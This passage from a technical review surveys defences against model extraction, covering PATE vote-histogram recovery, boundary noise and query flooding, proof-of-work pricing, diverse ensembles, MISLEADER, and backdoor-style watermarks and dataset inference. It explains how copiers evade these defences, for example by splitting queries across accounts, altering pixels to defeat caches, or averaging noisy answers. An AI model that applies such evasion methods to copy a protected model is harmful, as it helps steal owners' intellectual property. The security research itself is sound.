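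Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 15 MNIST histograms and 15 SVHN histograms, all from ensembles of 250 teachers and with equal numbers of close, middling and clear votes. The attacker could repeat a query until the total privacy loss reached a standard budget, an ε of 1.97 for MNIST and 4.96 for SVHN. The mean error, the share of votes assigned to the wrong class, was 0.11 on MNIST (about 27 of the 250 votes) and 0.05 on SVHN (12 or 13 votes). When the attacker could instead make 10,000 queries for each histogram, with several noise levels, the error was often as low as 0.03.

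Adding noise often helped the attacker. Without noise, the ensemble would return the same label every time, so repeating the query would reveal nothing about the other classes. The same is nearly true of a unanimous vote at σ = 40, where a losing class almost never outscores the winner. At σ = 100, each losing class does so about 4% of the time, which is often enough for the attacker to count. In many of the tests, more noise reduced both the attacker's error and the measured privacy loss. This effect has a limit, because extremely heavy noise would make all the labels equally common. On one SVHN histogram, the error was highest with almost no noise, fell as the noise grew, and had risen again by σ = 400.

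This attack can expose information about the person whose data the attacker sends, but it does not break differential privacy, which protects the teachers' training records. Wang and colleagues trained 250 models to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, after deleting the columns on education. The models disagreed more about people with doctorates, who made up only about 1% of the data. In a test set with equal numbers of people with and without doctorates, a rule that predicted a doctorate whenever less than 75% of the models agreed was right about 75% of the time.

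### What the votes are worth to a copier

Wang and colleagues did not try to copy the ensemble, so the value of their attack to a copier is an inference. A recovered histogram is a kind of soft label, and training on soft labels usually produces a better copy than training on the winning label alone. In the divided vote, the histogram would show the copier that 47% of the teachers chose the winning digit and 40% chose another.

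But recovering one histogram took either an entire privacy budget or 10,000 queries. Each answer uses less of the budget when the teachers agree, but a divided vote gets no such reduction, so a budget of 1.97 allows only about 125 repeats by the formula for the full privacy loss. The service would then have to close, and the copier would have one well-labelled photograph. If the owner enforced no budget, soft labels for 10,000 photographs would take 100 million queries. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, that costs $50,000, compared with $5 for hard labels on the same photographs. Almost any copier would do better to use the queries on new photographs, except perhaps one who wanted to fool the original model and cared about a handful of inputs on which its predictions were uncertain.

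A copier might also get part of the benefit without repeating a query. Suppose the copier sends 100 different images of a similar blurred digit, and the teachers divide on each as in the example. About 60 will get one label and 36 another. Ordinary training pushes a model to predict labels in the proportions it sees, so the copy would learn to be unsure about such digits. The noise would thus leak some soft information through hard labels. This too is an inference, and the effect would depend on how similar the images and their votes were.

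The service could defend against this by caching each answer and returning it whenever the same input comes back, so that the attacker sees one random result instead of thousands. Caching also saves privacy budget, since a repeated answer reveals nothing new. Wang and colleagues accept that caching would work in theory, but an attacker could alter a few pixels so that the service treats the image as new while the teachers vote as before. The service also cannot cache answers in systems that hide the queries from it.

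Wang (2024), in a master's thesis also called *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, discusses a further defence and a way around it. The service could group very similar inputs and limit the queries from each group. The attacker could respond with inputs that look quite different but produce the same output. Wang had not tested either idea. Both are less relevant to extraction than they might seem, because the cache doesn't affect a copier who sends each photograph only once.

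### Noise near the decision boundary

Tramèr and colleagues suggested in 2016 that differential privacy might protect the model itself, and Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) designed such a defence for two-class classifiers in *BDPL*. It hides the decision boundary, the surface in the input space where the model's answer changes from one class to the other. Many extraction attacks search for this boundary by sending pairs of very similar inputs and checking whether the answers differ.

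The owner chooses a distance Δ and treats every input within that distance of the boundary as sensitive. The service handles each query in this order:

1. If the input has come in before, return the stored answer.
2. Otherwise, move the input by Δ up and down along each of its features in turn, and run the model on every altered version.
3. If none of the altered versions changes the answer, return the true answer.
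4. If any of them does, return the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise, and store the result.

The probability is

p = ½ + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

Here ε has a different meaning from the one in PATE. It limits how confidently an attacker who sees two noisy answers to sensitive queries can tell whether the true answers were the same or different, by keeping the odds between e^−ε and e^ε. At ε = 0.01, p is about 0.535, so the answer is nearly random.

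Zheng and colleagues tested this defence on two public datasets, one of edible and poisonous mushrooms and one of adults with high and low incomes. The attacker copied a logistic regression and a small neural network for each dataset. With Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01, the copies' fidelity on inputs near the boundary fell by up to 12%. The benefit appeared only after about 5,000 queries, and fidelity levelled off by 20,000 at the latest. Flipping answers at random across all inputs, with the same effect on overall fidelity, protected the boundary 5% to 7% less well.

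The noise gives customers some wrong answers. In three of the four combinations of data and model, a little over 80% of the answers still matched the model's original output after 20,000 queries, and the fourth did worse. Zheng and colleagues expect most honest queries to fall far from the boundary, where answers get no noise. Many of a copier's queries would also fall there if the copier sent ordinary photographs instead of searching for the boundary. A copier who used active learning would get more noisy answers, because the inputs on which a copy is least confident tend to lie near the copy's own boundary.

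The method also needs much more computation for images. It runs the model two extra times for every input feature, so a mushroom record with 113 features needs 226 extra runs, while a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, would need 6,144.

### Flooding the service with repeats

A year later, *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) described an attack on this defence that repeats queries. For a linear model, the attack sends each query several times, averages the answers to remove the noise, and then solves for the parameters with the algebra of the 2016 attack. It starts with two copies of each query and keeps doubling the number until the estimate is precise enough. For nonlinear models, it uses the averaged answers to train a copy.

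Yan and colleagues tested the boundary noise defence on logistic regressions and simple neural networks for four small datasets. The copies still agreed with the original on more than 80% of test inputs, close to the rate with no defence. Yan and colleagues concluded that the defence gave very little protection.

The defence of Zheng and colleagues stores its answers, so repeating a query would return the same label every time and averaging would not help. Yan and colleagues never mention this cache, and their result depends on its absence. Demelius and colleagues describe the finding more exactly in their survey, where they say the attack defeats boundary noise "without caching".

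Yan and colleagues also tested query flooding on a much weaker version of the defence than Zheng and colleagues used for their main results. Yan and colleagues set ε to 1.0, at which a sensitive answer is true about 84% of the time and the majority of five repeats is right about 97% of the time. Zheng and colleagues set ε to 0.01, at which an attacker would need about 540 repeats to be right 95% of the time.

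That does not make the original version safe. Its guarantee compares two noisy answers, while a copier can pool hundreds of answers to slightly different inputs on each side of the boundary, all of which the cache would treat as new. Even at p = 0.535, the true answer is a little more common than the false one, and that small difference could be enough to locate a simple boundary. The fidelity of the copies did level off in tests by Zheng and colleagues, but their attacker was not designed to average out noise in this way.

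Yan and colleagues proposed a remedy that estimates how much information customers have gathered about the model and adds more noise as the total rises. It held the accuracy of copies to between 50% and 60%. They acknowledge that it slows the attack but does not stop it. As with PATE's privacy budget, honest customers also get worse answers as the total grows.

### A test of noisy training

In *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (May 2026) measured extraction from a model trained with differential privacy but without PATE. Their method limits each training record's influence on each model update and adds Gaussian noise to the update. The finished model gives fixed answers and spends no further privacy budget, so to a copier it resembles a PATE student.

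The model was a small neural network for FordA, a public collection of engine-noise recordings in two classes. The attacker sent either 15% or 30% of the test recordings, plus an equal number of slightly altered ones, and received only hard labels. Trieu and colleagues trained a copy on these labels and compared its accuracy with the original's on the remaining recordings, taking a larger gap to mean that extraction was harder. They repeated each test five times at eleven noise levels.

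With 30% of the test set as queries, the gap shrank as the noise rose:

| Noise level | ΔAccuracy (original minus copy) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.097 |
| 0.2 | 0.098 |
| 0.3 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.052 |
| 0.7 | 0.062 |
| 1.0 | 0.049 |
| 2.0 | 0.024 |

At the lowest noise level, ε was above 10,000 and the training gave no meaningful privacy. At a noise level of 1.0, ε was about 1. By the measure Trieu and colleagues chose, extraction became easier as privacy improved. They still conclude that noise makes the model harder to steal, and recommend a medium level, where the original remains useful and the copy performs worse.

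Their best support comes from the attacker with fewer queries. With 15% of the test set, the copy's accuracy was about 0.10 below the original's at a noise level of 0.5. But the accuracies they report for the lowest noise, about 72% for the original and 57% for the copy, imply a gap of 0.15. The gap at medium noise was smaller, and doubling the attacker's queries roughly halved it.

The accuracy gap between the original model and a copy is a poor measure of protection. If noise reduced the original to guessing, a copy that also guessed would match its accuracy, and the gap would vanish even though nobody had stolen anything useful. Fidelity, which is how often the copy's outputs match the original's, would have shown whether the copy followed the original, but Trieu and colleagues compared only measures of correctness.

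As noise rose from the lowest level to the highest, the original's accuracy fell about 12 points, from about 72% to 60%, on a task where guessing would score about 50%. With 30% of the test set as queries, the copy's accuracy fell about four points, from about 62% to roughly 58%, judging by the reported gap. Trieu and colleagues also write that differential privacy "does not, by itself, prevent black-box model extraction".

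## Using teacher votes and ensembles to make copying costlier

PATE's teachers tend to agree on typical inputs and disagree on strange ones, so their votes can be used to measure how unusual a query is. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues used the votes only for this purpose. Their service hides the votes from the customer and sets how much computation the customer must do before receiving an answer based on how much the teachers disagree. The answer comes unaltered from the original model.

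### Charging for disagreement

The service handles each batch of queries in five steps:

1. All the teachers vote on each input.
2. The service calculates the privacy cost that each answer would have under PATE, which rises with disagreement.
3. It adds these costs to the customer's running total and compares the total with what an ordinary customer would have reached after the same number of queries.
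4. It turns the difference into a puzzle, and a larger difference makes a harder puzzle.
5. The customer's computer solves the puzzle, the service checks the solution, and the original model answers the queries.

The puzzle comes from HashCash, a scheme against floods of unwanted requests that Bitcoin later adopted. The service sends a string, and the customer has to find a suffix that makes the hash of the two together start with k zero bits. A hash function scrambles its input into bits that nobody can predict without computing them, so the customer has to try suffixes until one works. Each bit is zero half the time, so a given suffix works with probability 1/2^k and the customer needs about 2^k tries on average. Twenty zero bits take about a million tries, and twenty-one take about two million. The service needs only one hash to check the solution.

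The service sets the difficulty using x, the absolute difference between the customer's total and the expected one. It aims for a solving time that grows as a^x, where a is slightly above 1. Dziedzic and colleagues used a = 1.0075 so that an ordinary customer's total time would at most double. Taken literally, this formula would give some of the copiers below puzzles that take years to solve, so the researchers must have capped or rescaled it in their experiments.

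This defence does not give the training records differential privacy. The service adds no noise to its answers, and the owner trained the original model on all the records using ordinary training. The service uses the privacy cost only to estimate how much information queries extract. Ten thousand ordinary MNIST queries had a total privacy cost of 2,576, which would be worthless as a guarantee. The difficulty of each puzzle also depends on the teachers' exact votes, so it could reveal a little about the records.

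### What the puzzles did to copiers

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the defence on classifiers for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, with 250 teachers for each of the first two and 50 for CIFAR-10. To represent an ordinary customer, they sent randomly chosen in-distribution images. The Knockoff attack used real photographs from another collection, and the data-free attack used images from a generator. The MixMatch attack used in-distribution images, then trained the copy on the answers and an equal number of unlabelled images.

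| Original model | Customer | Images sent | Queries | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | In-distribution | 10,000 | 73.6 | 83.9 | 98.4% |
| MNIST | MixMatch | In-distribution | 8,000 | 58.9 | 67.1 | 99.5% |
| MNIST | Knockoff | ImageNet | 10,000 | 73.6 | 21,283 | 98.7% |
| MNIST | Data-free | Artificial | 2,000,000 | 14,375 | 276,904 | 95.2% |
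| SVHN | MixMatch | In-distribution | 8,000 | 277.8 | 286.3 | 97.2% |
| SVHN | Knockoff | ImageNet | 24,000 | 833.3 | 33,413 | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | In-distribution | 8,000 | 131.8 | 163 | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff | CIFAR-100 | 30,000 | 494.4 | 86,185 | 87.8% |

On MNIST, the puzzles made the copier using ImageNet photographs take almost 290 times as long. The MixMatch copier's time rose by only 14%, as did the ordinary customer's, and its copy was slightly more accurate than the original model, which scored 99.4%. In another test, with a variant of the meter, the MixMatch copier reached 98.0% accuracy with 100 queries, and the puzzles raised its time from 0.69 to 0.97 seconds.

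Training on the ordinary customer's answers also produced a good copy, and the service cannot tell this customer from a copier who sends the same kinds of queries. The meter detects unusual queries rather than copying itself, so it adds almost no burden for a copier who has in-distribution images.

The defence makes copying harder for people without suitable images, but 21,283 seconds is still less than six hours of computing, and the slowest Knockoff attack in the table took about a day.

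### Ways around the charge

Fukuda (2023), in *Proof of Spacetime as a Defensive Technique Against Model Extraction Attacks*, objected that a copier can buy more computers to solve the puzzles. Dziedzic and colleagues describe HashCash as difficult to parallelise, but they concede that an attacker can give different puzzles to different machines. Several machines can also work on the same puzzle by each trying different suffixes.

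Opening more accounts may be an even easier way around the defence. The copier who sent 10,000 ImageNet photographs to the MNIST model ended 2,725 units above the ordinary customer's total. Splitting the same queries across 100 accounts would leave each account only about 27 units above the expected total, and the formula would then require roughly 20% more time than for an ordinary customer. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that every account still has to solve its own puzzles, and that the service could set the puzzle difficulty for each query separately instead of keeping a running total. This would remove the advantage of splitting, but they left it to future work.

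The tests included copiers who knew about the defence. One kind chose images that were already easy for its partly trained copy, which lowered the privacy cost but in most cases also made the copy less accurate. Another knew the exact privacy cost of every query in advance and sent those with the lowest privacy cost. This gave no advantage with in-distribution images, because their privacy costs hardly differed.

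With ImageNet photographs, the second kind of copier did much better in one case. This test used a variant of the meter without teachers, which finds the training records most similar to the query and counts their labels as votes. For 25,000 queries to the SVHN model, a copier who chose photographs at random needed 247,506 seconds, while one who chose those with the quickest puzzles needed 254 and still made a copy that was 88.3% accurate. A real copier would not know the puzzle times beforehand, and Dziedzic and colleagues point out that even a service that returns confidence scores reveals them only with the answer. But a copier could learn from the first few hundred puzzles which sorts of photograph lead to quick ones.

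### What honest customers and the owner pay

In the table, the puzzles add 14% to an ordinary MNIST customer's time, assuming the customer's images are typical. On CIFAR-10, a copier who sent 9,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, had a privacy cost only 18% higher than the ordinary customer's. Yet the puzzles raised the copier's time from 148 to 23,921 seconds. An honest customer whose photographs were slightly harder than usual could presumably face the same delay. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting upper and lower limits on the expected cost if honest customers vary a lot, but a wider range would also let more copiers through.

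The puzzles waste electricity too. One alternative is proof of elapsed time, in which secure hardware confirms that the customer's processor has stayed idle for a set period. In a blog post about the defence, Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot (2022) also mention charging more for queries with a higher privacy cost. This seems simpler for a service that already bills by the query, and the owner would receive the payment.

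The owner has to keep all the teachers running. Answering 64 SVHN queries took 0.25 seconds with the original model alone and 2.17 seconds with the privacy calculation. The time roughly doubled for MNIST and quadrupled for CIFAR-10. Multiplying these times by the number of queries gives almost exactly the "without puzzles" figures in the table, so those figures seem to include the teachers already. The ordinary SVHN customer in the experiment would have waited about nine times as long as with the original model alone. Using more machines would shorten the wait but would not reduce the owner's computing costs.

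The owner could avoid this extra computation by measuring each query by the original model's uncertainty, which takes almost no extra time to calculate. But a copier can estimate that uncertainty from the scores the model returns, whereas the privacy cost depends on training data the copier doesn't have.

### Could the meter work for open-ended text?

The meter depends on a fixed set of classes to vote on and a clear definition of ordinary use. A general-purpose model may have neither. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) considers this problem for image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that customers can use for their own tasks. It explains that the owner cannot predict those tasks, so almost any query might be legitimate. A small puzzle for every query would still prevent floods of requests, but the owner would struggle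 to give copiers harder puzzles than other customers.

The same difficulty applies to a language model that answers questions on any subject. An honest request for a poem might get a higher reading on the meter than a copier's arithmetic problem, because a poem can continue in many good ways. The meter would need to distinguish this harmless variety from real uncertainty. Running hundreds of teachers for every token would also take far more computation than running them once for each photograph.

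Tests of other methods suggest that ordinary-looking text queries would be hard to price. Liu and colleagues examined detectors that use only customers' queries. Two detected an attack that generated its questions from templates and follow-ups. When the copier drew questions from a fixed pool of existing ones, the detectors could barely distinguish them from normal traffic. These detectors do not use teacher votes, but a vote-based meter would have to price the same queries.

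Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, raise the cost of copying by adding noise to the confidence scores that a service returns to suspicious accounts. In one test on CIFAR-100, noise that left the original model with 75% of its usual accuracy reduced the copy's accuracy from 60.5% to about 50%. A copier who sent each photograph 16 times and averaged the scores recovered 60.4% accuracy but needed 16 times as many queries. When the service always added the same noise to the scores for a given photograph, repeating the query did not help. The tests on language models covered only multiple-choice questions, and the paper leaves free-form text to future work.

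### Ensembles that disagree on purpose

PATE's teachers disagree about unusual images, although they aren't trained to. In *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021) trained models to disagree about such images, so that a copier who queries the ensemble with them receives inconsistent training data.

Their defence uses five models. The owner trains them all to give correct answers on in-distribution images and different answers on a separate collection of out-of-distribution images. The training minimises

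L = average classification error + λ · log Σ exp(cos(y_a, y_b))

where y_a and y_b are the lists of scores that two models give to the same out-of-distribution image, and the sum runs over all pairs of models. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when the models put all their confidence in different classes. The number λ sets how much disagreement matters relative to accuracy.

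Only one of the five models answers each query, determined by a secret function of the image. Two different photographs of a forest may therefore go to models that give unrelated answers. For this function, Kariyappa and colleagues used a small network trained on a different, secret classification task. Its output usually stays the same when someone rotates or brightens the image, so a copier cannot easily send slightly altered versions of one photograph to all five models and average their answers.

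This ensemble resembles PATE only in using several models. All five are trained on the same records and no noise is added, so the ensemble does not provide differential privacy.

Kariyappa and colleagues allowed the Knockoff attack up to 50,000 queries, answered with soft labels. The last column of the table below shows results for an attacker who sent five randomly altered versions of each photograph and averaged the answers, which took five times as many queries. Flowers-17 contains flower photographs in 17 classes.

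| Original model | Images the copier sends | Copy of one ordinary model | Copy of the ensemble | Copy of the ensemble, with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 90.18% | 51.34% | 72.00% |
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 34.76% | 15.28% | 15.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.39% | 68.50% | 63.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 53.04% | 41.16% | 50.98% |
| Flowers-17 | Indoor scenes | 69.85% | 30.15% | 54.78% |

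The ensemble substantially reduced the copies' accuracy, while the owner's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Training the five models to disagree clearly mattered, because without it a copy of the CIFAR-10 ensemble was 84.25% accurate, almost as good as a copy of a single model. Averaging recovered much of the copies' lost accuracy on three of the five datasets, but made the CIFAR-10 copy worse. The owner has to train and store five models, although each answer needs little more computing than before.

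The defence depends on the copier using unusual images. Kariyappa and colleagues also tested an attack that starts with a few in-distribution images and alters them. On FashionMNIST, the ensemble reduced the copy's accuracy only from 73.28% to 72.34%. A copier with plenty of genuine in-distribution images should do even better, because the owner has trained all five models to classify such images correctly.

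Dziedzic and colleagues criticised the method because the owner has to choose unusual images for training without knowing what a copier will send. Kariyappa and colleagues reply that the disagreement carried over to images the models had not seen. Their MNIST test supports this, since the models learned to disagree about Japanese characters and the copier sent pictures of clothing. The CIFAR tests are weaker evidence because the models learned to disagree about photographs from Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were drawn.

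### MISLEADER

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, tried to remove the dependence on unusual queries. They replace the original model with new models that should be useful to customers but difficult to copy. If t is the original model, d a replacement and s a copy of that replacement, the objective is

min over d, max over s: E_P[L(t(x), d(x))] − λ · E_Q[L(s(x), d(x))]

Here L measures how far apart two models' answers are, P is the distribution of ordinary inputs, and Q is the distribution of the copier's queries. The first term keeps the replacement close to the original model on ordinary inputs. The second pushes it away from the best copy that a copier could train.

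The owner does not know Q, so the method simulates it by cropping, flipping, distorting and recolouring the owner's training images. Training then alternates between teaching a simulated copy to match the replacement's answers on these images and changing the replacement to make that harder, while keeping it close to the original. Cheng and colleagues train three replacements with different network designs and average their scores for every query. They varied the designs because copies were most accurate when they shared the design of the model they copied.

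The largest effects were on data-free attacks. With 20 million queries and soft labels, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 copy fell from 87.36% to 40.70%. With eight million queries and hard labels, it fell only from 84.67% to 71.04%. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the larger attack would cost $10,000, so a copier who could find suitable photographs would have little reason to attempt it.

*Let Them Steal* (2026) objects that defences of this kind gain security by reducing accuracy for customers. In the published results for MISLEADER, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.91% to 95.46%, but this compares three averaged models with a single one, and averaging tends to improve accuracy anyway. A comparison with three ordinary models, also averaged, would show whether the defence itself reduces accuracy. Like the five-model ensemble, MISLEADER trains every model on the same records and provides no differential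 privacy.

It is also unclear whether the method works against the ordinary-looking queries it was designed for. Cheng and colleagues report that it reduced the accuracy of a Knockoff copy on CIFAR-10 to 54.85%, compared with 85.39% for an undefended model and 68.50% for the five-model ensemble. They describe the attack's queries as similar to the training data, but the two comparison figures match those of Kariyappa and colleagues to the second decimal place, as do the figures for MNIST and CIFAR-100. In Kariyappa's experiments, the copier sent images from other collections.

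Cheng and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence, larger datasets and the expense of training to future work. A more basic limit comes from the objective. Its first term makes the replacement answer correctly on ordinary photographs, so a copier who sends ordinary photographs receives correct answers.

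## How a watermark is embedded in a model and read back

A model owner who cannot withhold correct answers from someone copying the model can still try to make the copy recognisable by embedding a watermark in the original model's weights or behaviour.

### What a watermark must do

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) described what they believed was the first watermark for a neural network. They adapted most of their requirements from those for watermarks in digital images. The marked model should be as accurate as an unmarked one. The owner should be able to read the mark quickly, but outsiders should not be able to find, read or change it. The mark should also survive ordinary changes to the model, such as further training.

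A watermark that has to settle an ownership dispute needs more than this. *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* adds that checking for the mark should produce very few false claims, so independent models must not show it, and that nobody should be able to find or forge a fake "ghost" watermark. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) precisely define one kind of forgery that should be impossible, in which someone who knows the watermarking method but has not seen the model prepares a key in advance that would claim it.

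Model extraction makes watermarking harder because the copier never receives the marked model. The mark has to pass through the model's answers into a newly trained network. The early methods addressed other kinds of theft. Uchida and colleagues wanted to protect models that developers share as files, and Adi and colleagues were concerned with customers who buy a model and then resell it.

### Bits hidden in the weights

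The method of Uchida and colleagues hides a string of bits in a network's weights. In their main test, they hid 256 bits in a network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs, using a layer with 64 filters of 576 weights each. The order of the filters is arbitrary, so the owner first averages them into a list w of 576 numbers, which stays the same if someone shuffles the filters.

The secret key is a matrix X with 256 rows and 576 columns, filled with random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each number in row j by the matching number in w and adds up the products:

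b_j = 1 if Σ_i X_ji w_i ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

In an unmarked network, each sum is as likely to be negative as positive, so about half the bits come out right. To get all of them right, the owner adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λ · E_R(w)

E_R(w) = −Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)]

Here E₀ is the ordinary loss for the task, λ scales the added term (0.01 in the tests), and y_j is the sum for bit j after a logistic function maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The added term is small when every y_j is close to its chosen bit, so training adjusts the weights until all 256 sums have the right sign, while X stays fixed.

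All the bits read correctly in the finished network, which had a test error of 7.97%, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one. The mark had little effect on the test error because a large network has many sets of weights that do the task about equally well, and the added term steers training towards one that also encodes the message. When the mark was instead embedded by changing the weights of a finished network without regard to the task, the test error had risen to 10.57% by the time every bit was right.

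If the owner fixed X and the message beforehand, the chance that an unrelated network would match all 256 bits is 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Otherwise the match proves nothing, because anyone with the weights can invent a key by drawing random rows and flipping the signs in each row that gives the wrong bit. Adi and colleagues point out that the method doesn't explicitly address fraudulent claims.

Reading the bits also requires the suspected copy's weights. A rival who copies a classifier and sells access to it reveals only its outputs, so the owner would need the rival's cooperation or a court order to get the weights.

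Even with access to the weights, the owner would probably not find the watermark in an extracted copy. The copier trains a separate network on the original's answers, using an ordinary loss with no term for the mark, and an answer such as "ship" doesn't reveal the sign of a secret sum. Many sets of weights would reproduce the same answers, so about half the bits in the copy should match by chance. The copier may also have chosen a different network design, with no layer of the right size to read.

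Uchida and colleagues report embedding a watermark through distillation, by retraining their network on its own predictions with the extra loss term included. This lets an owner add a mark without labelled data, but it does not carry the mark into anyone else's copy.

### Planted answers

Adi and colleagues put the mark in the model's behaviour, so the owner can check for it by sending queries. They adapted a known attack called a backdoor, in which someone trains a model to give chosen wrong answers to particular inputs. Suppose the owner of the ten-class photograph classifier uses their method with 100 triggers:

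1. Collect 100 abstract images and draw one of the ten classes at random for each. One of the images in the original study had the label "automobile".
2. Publish a dated, sealed record of the images and their labels.
3. Train the network on the ordinary photographs and the triggers together. Adi and colleagues added two triggers to each batch of photographs.
4. When a suspect model appears, send it the 100 images and count how many planted answers it returns.

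The marked CIFAR-10 network in their experiments returned all 100 planted answers and classified 93.81% of test photographs correctly. An unmarked network classified 93.42% correctly and gave seven of the planted answers, close to the ten expected from guessing. Chance could not explain a suspect model returning 95 planted answers, but it might explain 15, and the owner would then need a statistical test.

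The sealed record is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the triggers without revealing them. Without it, anyone could show a model 100 unusual images, write down its answers and claim to have planted them. The check also rejects any trigger whose planted answer is the natural one, since every good classifier would label a photograph of a ship "ship".

Opening the record reveals the triggers, and a thief who sees them can retrain the model to answer them differently. This matters little if a trusted judge does the checking and keeps the triggers secret. For public disputes, Adi and colleagues suggest planting several trigger sets and revealing one at a time, or using a cryptographic protocol that proves the match without revealing the triggers.

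Triggers need not be abstract pictures. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried three kinds on two image collections. According to VentureBeat's *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage*, these were training images with meaningful content added, images irrelevant to the task, and images with added noise. The researchers correctly identified every marked model by querying it remotely.

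An owner can make as many triggers as needed by adding a pattern to ordinary images, but *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (2019) warns that too prominent a pattern may also produce the planted answer in unrelated networks. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, give the example of a horizontal line near the top of a handwritten 1, which makes it look like a 7. If the planted answer is 7, an honest rival's model could well give it. Testing with 100 such images would not be more reliable, because they would all produce the same mistake. With separate images and random labels, an accidental match on one trigger makes a match on the next little more likely.

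### Why extraction drops ordinary triggers

The copier in the running example sends 10,000 photographs of ships, frogs and trucks. None of them looks like the owner's abstract images, so the original model answers them normally and no planted answer enters the copier's training data. The copy will still choose a class for each abstract image the owner sends, but its choices should match the planted answers about as often as any unmarked model's would.

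To measure this loss, Jia and colleagues trained models with ordinary triggers, then copied each one by having it label its own training data without the triggers. The table gives the watermark success rate (the share of trigger inputs that receive the planted answer) minus the rate for an unmarked model. Speech Commands contains recordings of ten spoken words.

| Data | Watermark success, original | Watermark success, copy | Task accuracy, original | Task accuracy, copy |
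|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.98% | 0.31% | 99.03% | 98.79% |
| FashionMNIST | 98.76% | 8.96% | 90.48% | 89.80% |
| Speech Commands | 98.67% | 3.55% | 98.11% | 97.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.90% | 7.83% | 85.82% | 81.62% |

In the first three rows, the copy kept almost all of the original's accuracy and lost nearly all of the watermark. The CIFAR-10 result is less informative because the watermark was already weak in the original.

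A tiny network that Jia and colleagues worked out by hand shows how this happens. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and should answer 1 if they add up to more than 1. The owner also plants a trigger: whenever x₂ is −1, the answer is 1. Writing R(z) for a unit that outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the marked network computes

R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

and answers 1 if the result is above zero. For ordinary inputs, this simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is exactly the task. At x₂ = −1 the middle unit outputs 0 and the next one outputs 1, which leaves x₁, so the network gives the planted answer.

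A copier who sends only ordinary inputs sees answers that fit x₁ + x₂ − 1. The copy in this example learned 0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1, which is nearly the same for ordinary inputs. But at x₂ = −1 the copy's result is at most −0.04, so it answers 0 and the watermark is gone. The unit that carried the watermark in the original also helped with ordinary inputs, but nothing in the copier's data required the copy to reproduce what that unit did below zero.

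Larger networks can further separate the main task from the watermark. Jia and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 units on MNIST, using a small white square in the corner of the image as the watermark's trigger. Ordinary digits and trigger images mostly activated different units, and the trigger images activated fewer, probably because a white square is easier to recognise than a handwritten digit. This separation is why the watermark hardly affects accuracy, but it also lets someone copying the model learn the task without the watermark. Entangled watermarks are designed to make the task and the watermark use the same units.

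Adi and colleagues' proof for their method does not cover this kind of theft. It applies to a thief who has the marked model and tries to remove the mark in less time than it would take to train a good model from scratch. They exclude anyone who trains a new model from scratch, since a thief with unlimited computing power and correct labels can always do that. A copier trains from scratch with labels obtained cheaply from the original model. VentureBeat likewise reported that the IBM method, by Molloy and colleagues, could not protect against extraction through a prediction API.

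### Fingerprints and dataset inference

An owner who never embedded a watermark can look for a fingerprint, a distinctive property the model already has and copies tend to inherit. Fingerprinting requires no change to training, so it does not reduce accuracy and works for models already in service. In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) proposed using traces of the training data as the fingerprint. They argue that every stolen copy contains some knowledge from the owner's private records, even if the thief made the copy using only the model's answers.

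The method measures margins, the distances between inputs and the model's decision boundary. Training tends to push the boundary away from the training examples, so a model's margins are usually slightly larger for these than for new examples of the same kind.

A simple linear model shows why. Suppose each input has some useful features and D features of pure noise with variance σ², and its class y is either −1 or +1. In the training procedure that Maini and colleagues analyse, the weights on the noise features become

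w₂ = Σ_i y_i n_i

where n_i is the noise in training example i. The noise in a new input has no connection with these weights, so on average it adds nothing to the margin. For a training example, the sum includes that example's own noise, which adds n_i · n_i to the margin, or Dσ² on average. A single record's margin varies too much to show this reliably, but averaging over many records can reveal it.

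The owner uses a procedure called Blind Walk to estimate the margin of a neural network that returns only hard labels. The owner adds noise to an image in a random direction, one step at a time, until the predicted label changes. The distance travelled is one measurement, and the owner collects 30 for each image. The owner then trains a small network on measurements from the original model to tell private training images from public ones. Finally, the owner repeats the walks on the suspect model and tests whether the small network's scores differ between the private and public images. The result is either "stolen" or "inconclusive".

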